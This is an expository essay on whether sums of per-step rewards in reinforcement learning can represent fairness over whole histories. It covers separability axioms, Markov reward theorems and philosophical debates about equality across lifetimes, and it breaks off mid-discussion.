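# Fairness over whole histories and the limits of adding up per-step reward

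## The question and a two-step example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. Its designer expresses the goal as a reward, a number for each step, and the agent learns to make the total large. The value of a sequence of events is then the sum of the values of its steps. Many goals fit this form. A robot that should leave a maze quickly can lose one point for every second it spends inside, and a shop's profit is the sum of its profits from each sale.

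Some ethical concerns fit less well because they apply to the whole course of events. Nobody can tell from a single step whether two people have fared equally, whether each has had enough, or whether a government has kept a promise it made years earlier. For example, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) note in *Remembering to Be Fair* that COVAX, the international programme that shared out Covid vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate and used past deliveries as an input to its allocation algorithm. When can a sum of per-step rewards express such a concern, and what should a designer do when it cannot?

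### Rewards, histories and returns

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states that the world can be in, a starting state, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the world moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends mostly on how the designer describes the state. For instance, the position of the pieces on a chessboard is not quite a Markov state, because a player may castle only if the king and rook have not yet moved. Including the remaining castling rights in the state fixes that problem.

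A history, or trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions from the start to a given time. For a program that makes hiring decisions, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) defines the history as the applicants so far and the decisions about them. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually gives each action a probability based only on the present state, but it can also depend on the time or the whole history. Because both the environment and the policy may be random, a policy leads to a probability distribution over histories.

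The per-step reward is a number for one transition, meaning a state, the action the agent takes there and the state that follows. If the number depends on that transition alone, the reward is Markov too. The return is the sum of the rewards along a history, and most designers discount the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the histories the policy might produce.

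Much of the appeal of this set-up is computational. The return from any step onwards equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next step. An algorithm can therefore compute a state's value from the values of the states that may follow it, without considering what came before. This method is called dynamic programming. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that the history of Markov rewards has had more to do with this convenience than with how much such rewards can express.

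### Utility over whole histories

A more general way to state a goal is to assign a number, the utility U, directly to each complete history. A return is one such utility, but U could also be the income of the poorest person at the end, or 1 if the government kept its promise and 0 if it did not. A utility is additively separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one step.

The case for using such a number comes from expected utility theory. Suppose an evaluator, such as the designer or a regulator, compares both single histories and lotteries over histories, such as a coin toss between two histories. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the evaluator does if and only if the evaluator's preferences meet four conditions. The evaluator can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If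 the evaluator finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then they find A at least as good as C (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not change which of the two the evaluator prefers (independence). If one lottery ranks between two others, the evaluator finds some mixture of those two exactly as good as it (continuity). The utility function is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, which change only its zero and unit.

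The theorem does not restrict how U combines what happens at different times. An evaluator can meet all four conditions and still value the same event differently after different pasts. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes utility a function of the full history so far and the plan ahead, and gives the example of the same plan following either a traumatic history or an elating one. Expected utility alone therefore does not justify adding up per-step rewards, which also requires further conditions, the separability axioms.

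### One item for Ann or Bob

Suppose an agent gives away one item at each of two steps, each time to either Ann (A) or Bob (B). The four possible histories are AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter shows who gets the first item. The state contains no record of the past.

Ann and Bob are the stakeholders, the people whose benefits and burdens count. To judge a history, the evaluator needs a welfare function, a rule that turns the stakeholders' individual levels into one number. Alamdari and colleagues list three well-known ones: the sum, the minimum and the product. The sum is 2 in all four histories, so an evaluator who only adds up items has no preference among them. The minimum and the product are both 1 for AB and BA and 0 for AA and BB. With the minimum as U, this fair evaluator prefers AB to AA and BA to BB.

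We now look for per-step rewards that agree. We write r₁(A) for the reward for giving Ann the first item, r₂(A) for giving her the second, and r₁(B) and r₂(B) for the same rewards for Bob. The rewards may differ between the two steps, so they already include any discounting.

- AB beats AA only if r₁(A) + r₂(B) > r₁(A) + r₂(A), which means r₂(B) > r₂(A).
- BA beats BB only if r₁(B) + r₂(A) > r₁(B) + r₂(B), which means r₂(A) > r₂(B).

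No two numbers can do both. The first-step reward cancels out of each line, so adjusting it does not help. Making the rewards larger or turning them into penalties does not help either.

A designer can still get fair behaviour by giving the agent one point for giving Ann the first item and one point for giving Bob the second. The agent will then learn to produce AB. But BA scores lower than AA and BB under this scheme, even though it also gives each person one item.

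| History | Items for Ann | Items for Bob | Fair utility (minimum) | Return under "Ann first, Bob second" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

BA is just as equal as AB, but it ranks last. If Bob gets the first item by accident, this reward favours giving him the second as well.

How much that matters depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if it only means making one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward can always do it, at least when the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They prefer a stricter test, that the reward rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment usually won't find the best policy and the reward must still correctly rank the imperfect ones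 it does find. They also describe a general form of the Ann and Bob problem, in which the goal is to raise the smaller of two totals and each action adds one unit to one of them. The right action may then depend on the totals so far.

### The interaction between steps

A single number measures what goes wrong in the example. Define the interaction between the two steps as

I = U(AA) + U(BB) − U(AB) − U(BA).

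For the fair evaluator this is 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Regrouped, the sum is [U(AA) − U(AB)] − [U(BA) − U(BB)]. The first bracket is the gain from giving the second item to Ann instead of Bob when Ann already has one, and the second bracket is the same gain when Bob already has one. The interaction is the difference between these gains, so it measures how much the value of the second step depends on the first.

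For any sum of per-step rewards, the interaction is

[r₁(A) + r₂(A)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(B)] − [r₁(A) + r₂(B)] − [r₁(B) + r₂(A)] = 0,

because each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Moving the zero of the utility scale leaves I unchanged, and changing the unit only rescales it. Its sign is therefore a fact about the evaluator's preferences, whatever scale one picks.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest published example to this one, and the same arithmetic explains it. An agent moves between two states and has two actions, and it must take each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies do this, but any Markov reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the two policies that repeat a single action optimal. In Ann and Bob's terms, zero interaction means that the values of AA and BB have the same sum as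 the values of AB and BA, so if AB and BA both have the highest possible value, AA and BB must have it too.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. In small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and checked whether some Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. Random sets of policies are not ethical goals, so the experiment does not measure how often fairness goals fail this way, but it shows that the failures are not limited to contrived cases.

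Interaction also affects choices under risk. A coin toss between AB and BA gives Ann and Bob each a one-half chance of getting each item, and so does a coin toss between AA and BB. A sum of per-step rewards depends only on the chances at each step, so it gives both tosses the same expected value. Under the fair evaluator, the first toss has an expected value of 1 and the second has an expected value of 0. In general, the first expected value minus the second is −I/2, where I is the interaction.

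Economists call this preference correlation aversion. Peter and Rey (2022), in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking*, define it for two attributes such as wealth and health. A correlation-averse person would rather toss a coin between losing some wealth and losing some health than between losing both and losing neither. The idea goes back at least to Richard (1975), who showed in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* that additive utility rules out this kind of risk aversion. Rationality does not require correlation aversion, and Peter and Rey report that economists commonly assume the opposite preference for wealth and health.

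*Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) applies the comparison to consumption over time. In one gamble, a single coin toss sets consumption at either 1 in every period or 0 in every period, while in the other, each period has its own toss. For Ann and Bob, a single toss gives AA or BB, so the expected fair utility is 0. Separate tosses give an equal split half the time, so the expected fair utility is one half. Stanca notes that the single toss also reveals the future early, which some people value. The two-step example leaves this out.

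Preferences over lotteries can reveal an interaction that a ranking of certain histories doesn't show. Suppose the evaluator cares only about Ann, and U is the square root of the number of items she gets, so a second item does her less good than the first. Then U is about 1.41 for AA, 1 for AB and BA, and 0 for BB. A reward of one point per item for Ann ranks these four histories correctly. But I is about −0.59, so the evaluator prefers one item for Ann for certain to a coin toss between two and none. The one-point reward cannot reproduce that preference.

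### Recording who had the first item

The contradiction disappears if the state at the second step includes who received the first item. The state is then either "Ann has one" or "Bob has one", and the reward can differ between them. Suppose the reward is 1 for giving to Bob when Ann has one, 1 for giving to Ann when Bob has one, and 0 for everything else. The return is now 1 for AB and BA and 0 for AA and BB, exactly the fair utility. The utility is unchanged and its interaction is still −2, but the second reward can now depend on the first step through the state.

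In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give a recipe that works for any utility over histories. The reward for each step is the utility of the history up to and including that step, minus the utility of the history just before it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The authors note that the reward generally depends on the entire history so far, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Abel and colleagues doubted that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

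With two people and twenty items, there are 1,048,576 possible histories. But an evaluator who cares only about the final split needs only a running count of Ann's items, which takes at most 21 values (the step number then gives Bob's count). So how much the state must grow to include the past depends on which facts about the past the evaluator cares about.

### Three concerns and four views

Inequality aversion is a preference for the more equal of two distributions of the same total. A sufficiency threshold is a level that each stakeholder should reach, and any shortfall counts specially. A ratchet is a commitment not to lower or withdraw a level or benefit once it has been granted.

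All three can create interaction between steps, and its sign can vary. Suppose U is 1 when Ann has enough and 0 otherwise. If she needs one item, I = 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. If she needs two, only AA gives her enough, so I = +1. For a ratchet, suppose each step either provides a benefit (G) or does not (N), and withdrawing the benefit lowers U by one point. Only the history GN loses a point, so U(GG) + U(NN) − U(GN) − U(NG) = +1.

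Inequality aversion also doesn't specify when to measure inequality. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One schedule sends 20,000 doses a month to the first country for two months, then 20,000 a month to the second. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 under either schedule, but under the first, the second country has none for the first two months. *Temporal Fair Division* (2026), which studies how to divide goods and chores over time, addresses the same concern by requiring fairness after every arrival. Strict equality at every step is impossible in the Ann and Bob example because one of them has to go first.

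There are four main views on how to account for fairness over a whole history. The first is that a sum of per-step rewards is enough, because it can represent any preferences that satisfy the separability axioms, and a preference that violates them needs either a better description of the state or reconsideration. The second is that equality concerns whole lives or whole histories, so nobody can settle the value of a step without knowing the rest. The third is to keep the sum but add to the state whatever record of the past is needed, such as the name of the first recipient. The fourth places fairness in the policy instead of the reward. On that view, a coin toss between AA and BB may be fair to Ann and Bob because each can expect one item on average, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

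## The view that a sum is enough: the separability conditions

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The best argument for it rests on the conditions that an evaluator's preferences must meet for a sum of rewards to rank histories, and lotteries over them, in the same order. If a reasonable evaluator should accept those conditions anyway, a designer can use a sum without distorting the goal, and can maximise it with dynamic programming.

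Economists found most of the conditions decades ago while studying how people spread consumption over time. The weakest conditions concern only histories that happen for certain, while stronger ones also restrict how the evaluator ranks lotteries.

### Independence between steps

A set of steps is separable, or preferentially independent, if the evaluator ranks what could happen at those steps the same way whatever happens at the other steps. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an everyday example where this condition fails. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she also has ten gallons of petrol, but not if she has none.

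If the utility is a sum of per-step terms, every set of steps is separable, because the terms for the fixed steps cancel. Conversely, Debreu (1960) proved in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* that if every set of steps is separable and at least three steps matter to the evaluator, then some sum of per-step terms ranks the histories correctly. The theorem also assumes continuous preferences and outcomes that can vary continuously, such as litres of water rather than whole items. The terms are unique up to a common positive factor and a constant for each step.

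With two steps, separability requires only that the ranking at each step not depend on the other step. If each step yields an amount of money and more is always better, every evaluator satisfies this condition. With three steps the condition is much stronger, because the rate at which the evaluator would trade money at one step for money at another must not depend on what happens at the third. For two steps, Debreu needed an extra condition called double cancellation. In its simplest form, if (x₁, x₂) is as good as (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) is as good as (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) must be as good as (z₁, y₂). Any sum has this property, since adding the equations for the first two comparisons and cancelling the shared terms gives the third.

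Bergstrom shows that double cancellation can fail with the utility U = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂². The histories (1, 1) and (3, 0) both have utility 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both have utility 17. Double cancellation would then make (1, 2) and (8, 0) equally good, but their utilities are 7 and 8. Each step is separable because more is always better at both steps, but no sum ranks these histories correctly.

Twenty steps have over a million subsets, so checking every one would be laborious. The economist W. M. Gorman found a shortcut in *The Structure of Utility Functions* (1968). If two overlapping sets are separable, so are their union, their overlap and the parts they do not share. It is therefore enough to check neighbouring pairs, and twenty steps have only 19. The shortcut needs a strict form of separability. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where it fails under a looser definition,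 which lets a preference become indifference when the rest of the history changes. Evaluators who care about sufficiency can have such preferences, because they may stop caring about further items once Ann has enough.

The fair evaluator from the two-step example fails the basic condition, because their ranking at the second step depends on who received the first item. But separability still allows some concern for equality. Suppose each step gives something to both people, and the evaluator adds up the smaller of the two amounts from each step. This utility is a sum, and it favours equality within every step, but under it a gain for Bob today cannot make up for a gain that Ann had yesterday.

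### Stationarity and a constant discount

Debreu's terms can differ from step to step in any way, whereas a return uses the same reward function throughout and multiplies later rewards by a power of γ. Stationarity, a condition from Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), restricts Debreu's sum to the form of a return. It says that if two plans for an infinite future have the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which plan is better.

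Stationarity combined with a sum forces a constant discount. The value of a plan is v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) and so on. If all plans share the same first period, only the terms from v₂ onwards affect the ranking, and by stationarity those terms must rank the remaining periods just as the whole sum would if they came first. Because the terms are unique up to a common factor and constants, each term must be the same factor γ times the one before it, apart from constants that do not affect the ranking. Koopmans also proved that continuity, stationarity and a condition he called sensitivity imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. Discounting thus follows from the structure of the preferences, without a separate assumption that people are impatient.

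Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most such results concern streams of consumption or income without uncertainty. They also exclude what the economist Peter Diamond called "certain types of intertemporal complementarity", where the value of one period depends on another. A review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue concluded that the discounted sum "has little empirical support" as a description of how people choose. Pitis replies that this evidence does not refute the sum as a standard of rationality, because people often violate such standards.

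### Lotteries and the chances at each step

*Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965) extended the idea to gambles. The marginal distribution of a step is the probability of each outcome at that step, regardless of what happens at the others. Additive independence means that two gambles with the same marginal distributions at every step are equally good. Fishburn showed that, under this condition, the utility is a sum of per-step terms.

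For two steps the proof is short. Pick any reference outcomes, a for the first step and b for the second. Compare a coin toss between (x₁, x₂) and (a, b) with a coin toss between (x₁, b) and (a, x₂). Both tosses give x₁ or a at the first step and x₂ or b at the second, each with probability one half, so they are equally good. Therefore

U(x₁, x₂) = U(x₁, b) + [U(a, x₂) − U(a, b)].

The first term depends only on the first step, and the bracketed term depends only on the second. Two steps are enough for the argument because preferences over lotteries determine how large the differences between outcomes are, as well as how the outcomes rank. If x₁ and x₂ stand for giving the item to Ann, and a and b for giving it to Bob, the equation becomes I = 0, where I is the interaction.

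Additive independence is stronger than Debreu's condition. Bergstrom gives the example U = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂), which becomes a sum when we take its logarithm, ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂). The logarithm ranks histories as U does when outcomes are certain, but it ranks lotteries differently. If x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, then I = U(1,1) + U(0,0) − U(1,0) − U(0,1) = 4 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 1. An evaluator with this U therefore prefers a coin toss between two good steps and two bad steps to a guarantee of one good step and one bad step.

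### From streams of goods to Markov decision processes

These theorems assume that every combination of outcomes at different steps is a possible history. The philosopher John Broome cautions in *The Separability Theorems* (2017) that the published proofs depend on this assumption, which may be objectionable in some contexts. A Markov decision process violates it because each transition has to start in the state where the previous one ended, so reinforcement learning needed its own theorems.

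Pitis gave one in 2019. The evaluator ranks prospects, each of which is a current state plus a policy to follow from there. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, Pitis assumes dynamic consistency, which means that the evaluator ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way just before and just after taking it. The ranking before the action and the ranking after it then both come from expected utilities, and they agree. One utility must therefore equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. In symbols, for a state s, an action a and a later plan Π,

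U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that may come next. The constant R acts as a reward and the multiple Γ as a discount. This discount can vary with the state and action, and it can even exceed 1 as long as discounting wins out in the long run.

Pitis uses a cliff walk to argue that a fixed discount is too restrictive. An agent walks forever along one of three parallel paths and can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes that include jumps. With one state per path and γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best available choices imply that the high path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, instead of 50 and 0, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed discount below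 1, although the original utilities don't look irrational.

For any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward function still gives the best policy its correct value. But that function can rank worse policies in the wrong order, which matters if agents rarely find the best policy, as Skalse and Abate argued.

The fair evaluator can accept dynamic consistency. They plan to give the second item to whoever lacks one, and when the time comes they still want to. But they reject an assumption that Pitis makes before stating any axioms, that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or the history. (Stéphane Zuber has shown that demanding both consistency and indifference to the past severely restricts a social evaluator who respects individuals' preferences.) Pitis notes that a designer can always satisfy the assumption by redefining the state, treating two histories as the same state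 only if they lead to the same preferences about the future. There may be uncountably many such states even if the original environment has finitely many.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar formula more directly, with preferences over lotteries of finite histories and one extra axiom, memorylessness. Suppose that L and M are lotteries over what happens from state s onwards, and that h is any history that ends in s. Memorylessness means that the evaluator prefers L to M after h if and only if they prefer L to M when starting from s. With the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, this holds exactly when

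u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where t·h is the transition t followed by the history h, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. The empty history has utility zero. The designer then needs only two numbers for each transition instead of one for each history. If the values of all policies are well defined, some best policy depends only on the current state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get the plain sum, with m(t) = 1 everywhere, by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Under memorylessness, swapping one past for another that ends in the same state doesn't change how the evaluator ranks two futures. Additivity extends this to futures that are only parts of larger lotteries, as long as the swap affects parts with equal probability. They concede that the axiom is hard to interpret directly and suggest looking at one of its consequences, which is that if parts of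 a history are already settled, the evaluator can choose the rest without considering them.

### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues allowed the environment and the policy to depend on the whole history, and they replaced these axioms with a single one that contains the discount. They call it Temporal γ-Indifference. Each transition t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. Let p = 1/(1 + γ(t)). Then for any two histories h₁ and h₂, or lotteries over histories, the evaluator must find these two lotteries equally good:

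- t·h₁ with probability p, and h₂ with probability 1 − p;
- t·h₂ with probability p, and h₁ with probability 1 − p.

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1, so that p is one half. A coin toss decides which of two histories happens, and the designer may put the transition t before either one. The axiom requires the evaluator to be indifferent between these two options. A fair evaluator is not indifferent if t is "Ann gets an item", h₁ is "Ann gets an item" and h₂ is "Bob gets an item". Putting t before h₁ leads to either two items for Ann or one for Bob, so one person always ends up with nothing and the expected fair utility is zero. Putting t before h₂ leads to either one item each or one for Ann, which has an expected fair utility of one half.

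For other values of γ(t), the axiom means that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues' main theorem is that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions if and only if some utility obeys u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) and its expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order as the preferences.

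The main step of the proof is to let h₂ be the empty history and set its utility to zero. The two lotteries are then t·h with probability p and nothing otherwise, and t alone with probability p and h otherwise. They have equal expected utility, so

p·u(t·h) = p·u(t) + (1 − p)u(h).

Dividing by p gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), because (1 − p)/p = γ(t). Setting r(t) = u(t), the utility of that single transition, gives the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) and u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂) both equal r(t), and rearranging this equality gives the axiom.

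Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that builds the theorem's rewards and discounts by asking the evaluator to compare single transitions and the same transitions repeated once. If u(t) is not zero, these comparisons are enough, because u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t) determines the discount. The amount of work depends on the number of possible transitions, not on the length of the histories.

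Bowling and colleagues compare policies by assuming that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes this assumption as natural but "just one choice", and suggests that researchers have probably explored only a small part of the possible ways to connect rewards with preferences.

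### What a variable discount can and cannot repair

The discounts in these theorems can depend on the transition, so the return is more flexible than a strict sum. It equals r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, which means earlier transitions can change the weight of a later reward. In the two-step example, giving Ann the first item could change how much the second item counts. Is this flexibility enough to represent the fair evaluator's preferences?

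Let d be the undiscounted value of giving the second item to Ann minus that of giving it to Bob. The fair utility of AA is 1 lower than that of AB, so γ(A)·d must equal −1. The fair utility of BA is 1 higher than that of BB, so γ(B)·d must equal +1. Whatever d is, one of the two discounts must be negative. No version of the theorems allows that, including those of Pitis and of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, where the discount can exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the closely related two-state example from Abel and colleagues, and attribute the problem to Temporal γ-Indifference.

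Other utilities in which the steps interact do fit. The table covers five utilities for the two-step example. In the first four, the reward is 1 for giving an item to Ann and 0 for giving an item to Bob, and the discount after giving to Bob is 1.

| Utility | Interaction | Can a sum rank certain histories? | Discount needed after giving to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Ann's items | 0 | Yes | 1 |
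| Square root of that number | −0.59 | Yes | 0.41 |
| 2 to the power of that number, minus 1 | +1 | Yes | 2 |
| 1 if Ann has at least one item | −1 | No | 0 |
| Smaller of Ann's and Bob's totals | −2 | No | None that works |

Pitis allows a discount of 2, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, but Bowling and colleagues do not. Bowling's theorem does allow a discount of 0, which memorylessness rules out. For example, an evaluator who only wants Ann to have one item is indifferent to whether she gets a second once she has the first, and memorylessness forbids a past event from erasing a preference in this way.

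A reward with variable discounts can therefore represent some preferences in which steps interact. Such a discount can shrink, enlarge or remove the importance of what comes later, but it can't reverse which of two futures is better, as equality between Ann and Bob requires. Variable discounts are also limited for the square root. Because the discount depends only on the transition, each further item must be worth the same fraction of the one before. With three steps, a discount of 0.41 makes Ann's third item worth about 0.17, but under the square root it should be worth about 0.32.

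### Independence over time and independence of lotteries

The fair evaluator can disagree with these axioms and still accept expected utility theory, though the two are easy to confuse because one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions is also called independence. That condition requires someone who prefers an apple to a banana to also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. This is plausible because the person never gets both the fruit and the chocolate, so the chocolate can't make the apple any better or worse.

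Unlike alternative outcomes of a lottery, two steps of the same history both happen, so one can affect the value of the other. Petrol makes a car more useful, and Ann's first item makes a second item for her less urgent. The argument for independence in lotteries therefore does not support independence over time. The fair evaluator maximises the expected value of the smaller total, so they satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and violate only the temporal axiom.

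Bowling and colleagues describe a consequence of lottery independence that they call sequential consistency. The best way to continue after a given history should not depend on other histories that could have happened but did not. The fair evaluator satisfies this condition because they consider only who actually has an item. An evaluator who cares whether Bob had a fair chance at an item he failed to get also considers what could have happened, and that concern can violate lottery independence.

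If only the temporal axiom fails, the utility U still exists, and the designer can try to write it as a sum of per-step rewards by describing the state differently. If lottery independence fails, no utility function has an expected value that ranks all the lotteries correctly, so there is no U to write as a sum.

### The case for accepting the conditions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. In a Markov world, the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that the state should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But evaluation can depend on records that prediction doesn't need. For example, a fair evaluator needs to know who received the first item, even if that has no effect on what can happen next.

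A defender of the sum can answer that the state was incomplete. Ann already having an item is a fact about the present, so if it matters, the designer should have included it in the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past when preferences are not memoryless. This reply works for Ann and Bob, but it greatly weakens the claim that a sum is enough. If the state can include anything, a suitable reward always exists, as the recipe with a history-dependent reward showed. The claim rules something out only if the contents of the state are restricted, such as by a limit on its size or a requirement that it describe only what affects future events.

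Pitis offers a different defence, arguing that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, an observer could learn little about future behaviour from past experience. Methods that learn a reward from people's choices rely on such assumptions. For example, in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) take it as an axiom that some reward function expresses a person's preferences, though they note that one could derive this from more basic axioms. With this axiom, they show how to recover the person's goals even if the person has mistaken beliefs about the environment.

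The same assumption can mislead a learner if the person cares about the past. Suppose someone chooses AB over AA as often as BA over BB, and the state does not record who got the first item. Choosing AB is evidence of a higher reward for giving the second item to Bob, and choosing BA is equal evidence of a higher reward for giving it to Ann. A standard statistical fit will make the two rewards equal, representing the person as indifferent about who gets the second item even though they have a firm preference every time.

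### Recent extensions

Work from 2025 and 2026 has relaxed several of the conditions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. A designer could use this to give safety absolute priority over profit. This change does not solve the problem of Ann and Bob, because each number on the list still follows the additive formula. AB must score at least as high as AA on the first number, and BA at least as high as BB. Both can hold only if the first number is the same whether Ann or Bob receives the second item. The same argument then applies to each later number in turn, so the evaluator is indifferent to who receives the second item.

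*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) questions which kinds of randomness the axioms should cover. Pitis applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions both to the agent's own random choices and to chance events in the environment. The 2026 paper applies them only to the environment, and then needs another assumption to extend the recursive formula to agents that choose at random. The two kinds of randomness may also differ ethically, because an agent chooses to toss a coin between Ann and Bob but does not choose the weather.

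Other work keeps dynamic programming but replaces the sum as the objective. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts Bowling's axiom to a fixed discount γ and applies it to utilities of the total return. A utility satisfies the adapted axiom if multiplying returns by γ only scales their utilities by a common factor and shifts them by a constant. The smaller of two people's totals has this property, because multiplying both totals by γ also multiplies the smaller one by γ. *The syntax and semantics of goals* adds that this line of work supports goals such as keeping a total within a given range, using a running "stock" in the state.

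*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* goes further and lets preferences depend on the full history, while keeping a form of dynamic consistency. If, given the history so far, one continuation is at least as good as another in every state that may come next, then a plan with that continuation is at least as good now as a plan with the other. The fair evaluator satisfies this condition, so it can work backwards from the last step, deciding who gets the second item for each possible first recipient and then choosing the first recipient. The convenience of dynamic programming is therefore a weaker argument for separability than it seems. However, the computation is only practical if the evaluator can replace the full history with a much shorter summary.

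## The view that equality concerns whole lives or whole histories

Adding up per-step rewards requires valuing each step without looking at the others. Many egalitarians think equality can't be judged this way, because it concerns how people fare over their whole lives. Others object to inequality at any one time, even if it evens out later. Which parts of people's lives should be compared determines whether a concern for equality can be written as a sum over time.

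### Equality between whole lives

The most common view is that equality concerns whole lives. Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, bases this view on the idea that moral equality is equality between persons. The comparison should therefore be between aspects of a life as a whole, such as health, education, work and self-respect, rather than momentary experiences and desires.

Nagel also discusses the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a person can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but a gain for Bob does not compensate Ann for her loss. Rawls used this against utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's gains and losses. Nagel replies that the argument shows only that if equality matters, it matters between lives and not within them. For example, a student who has a hard year and then a good career has no complaint against their later self. On Nagel's account, theories of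 personal identity merely set the size of the units to compare. If Ann at twenty and Ann at seventy were two different people, an egalitarian would have to compare them too.

Personal responsibility is another reason to choose whole lives. Wagland points out in *Social Injustice* that if people received a fresh equal share at every stage of life, they could waste each share and wait for the next, at the expense of those who had saved. A single share for a whole life gives them a reason to plan.

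In 1989 the philosopher Dennis McKerlie stated this view, now called complete-lives egalitarianism, to question it. On this view, people's shares of resources or welfare should be equal when we add up what they receive over their complete lives. In Larry Temkin's version, which Wagland also quotes, an egalitarian should care that Ann is worse off than Bob only to the extent that her life as a whole is worse than his.

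### Taking turns

Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, rejects the view that equality concerns only whole lives. He imagines that God has two equally deserving servants, Job1 and Job2. For forty years Job1 enjoys every blessing while Job2 lives in misery, and for the next forty years they trade places. Their lives are equally good overall, so a complete-lives egalitarian has no objection. Temkin objects to this arrangement, and also to a caste system whose members rotate so that everyone spends the same time in each caste.

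One alternative is to compare people at the same time, which philosophers call comparing simultaneous segments. Another is to compare corresponding segments, such as Ann's childhood with Bob's, even if they were decades apart. The choice matters in practice. Temkin notes that many of today's elderly people are worse off than today's young people because of poor health and the loss of loved ones, but it is much less clear that they are worse off than the young will be at the same age, or over their whole lives. *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* describes another option, which is to compare the best segment of one life with the best segment of another, then the second-best segments, and so on.

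Each alternative also has problems. Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, divide lives into four stages. In one society, half the people have welfare levels of 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the other half have 0, 0, 10 and 10. In a second society, half have 10 at every stage and the other half have 0. If everyone is born at the same time, the usual ways of adding up inequality between simultaneous or corresponding segments give the same total for both societies, even though half the people in the second have 0 throughout their lives.

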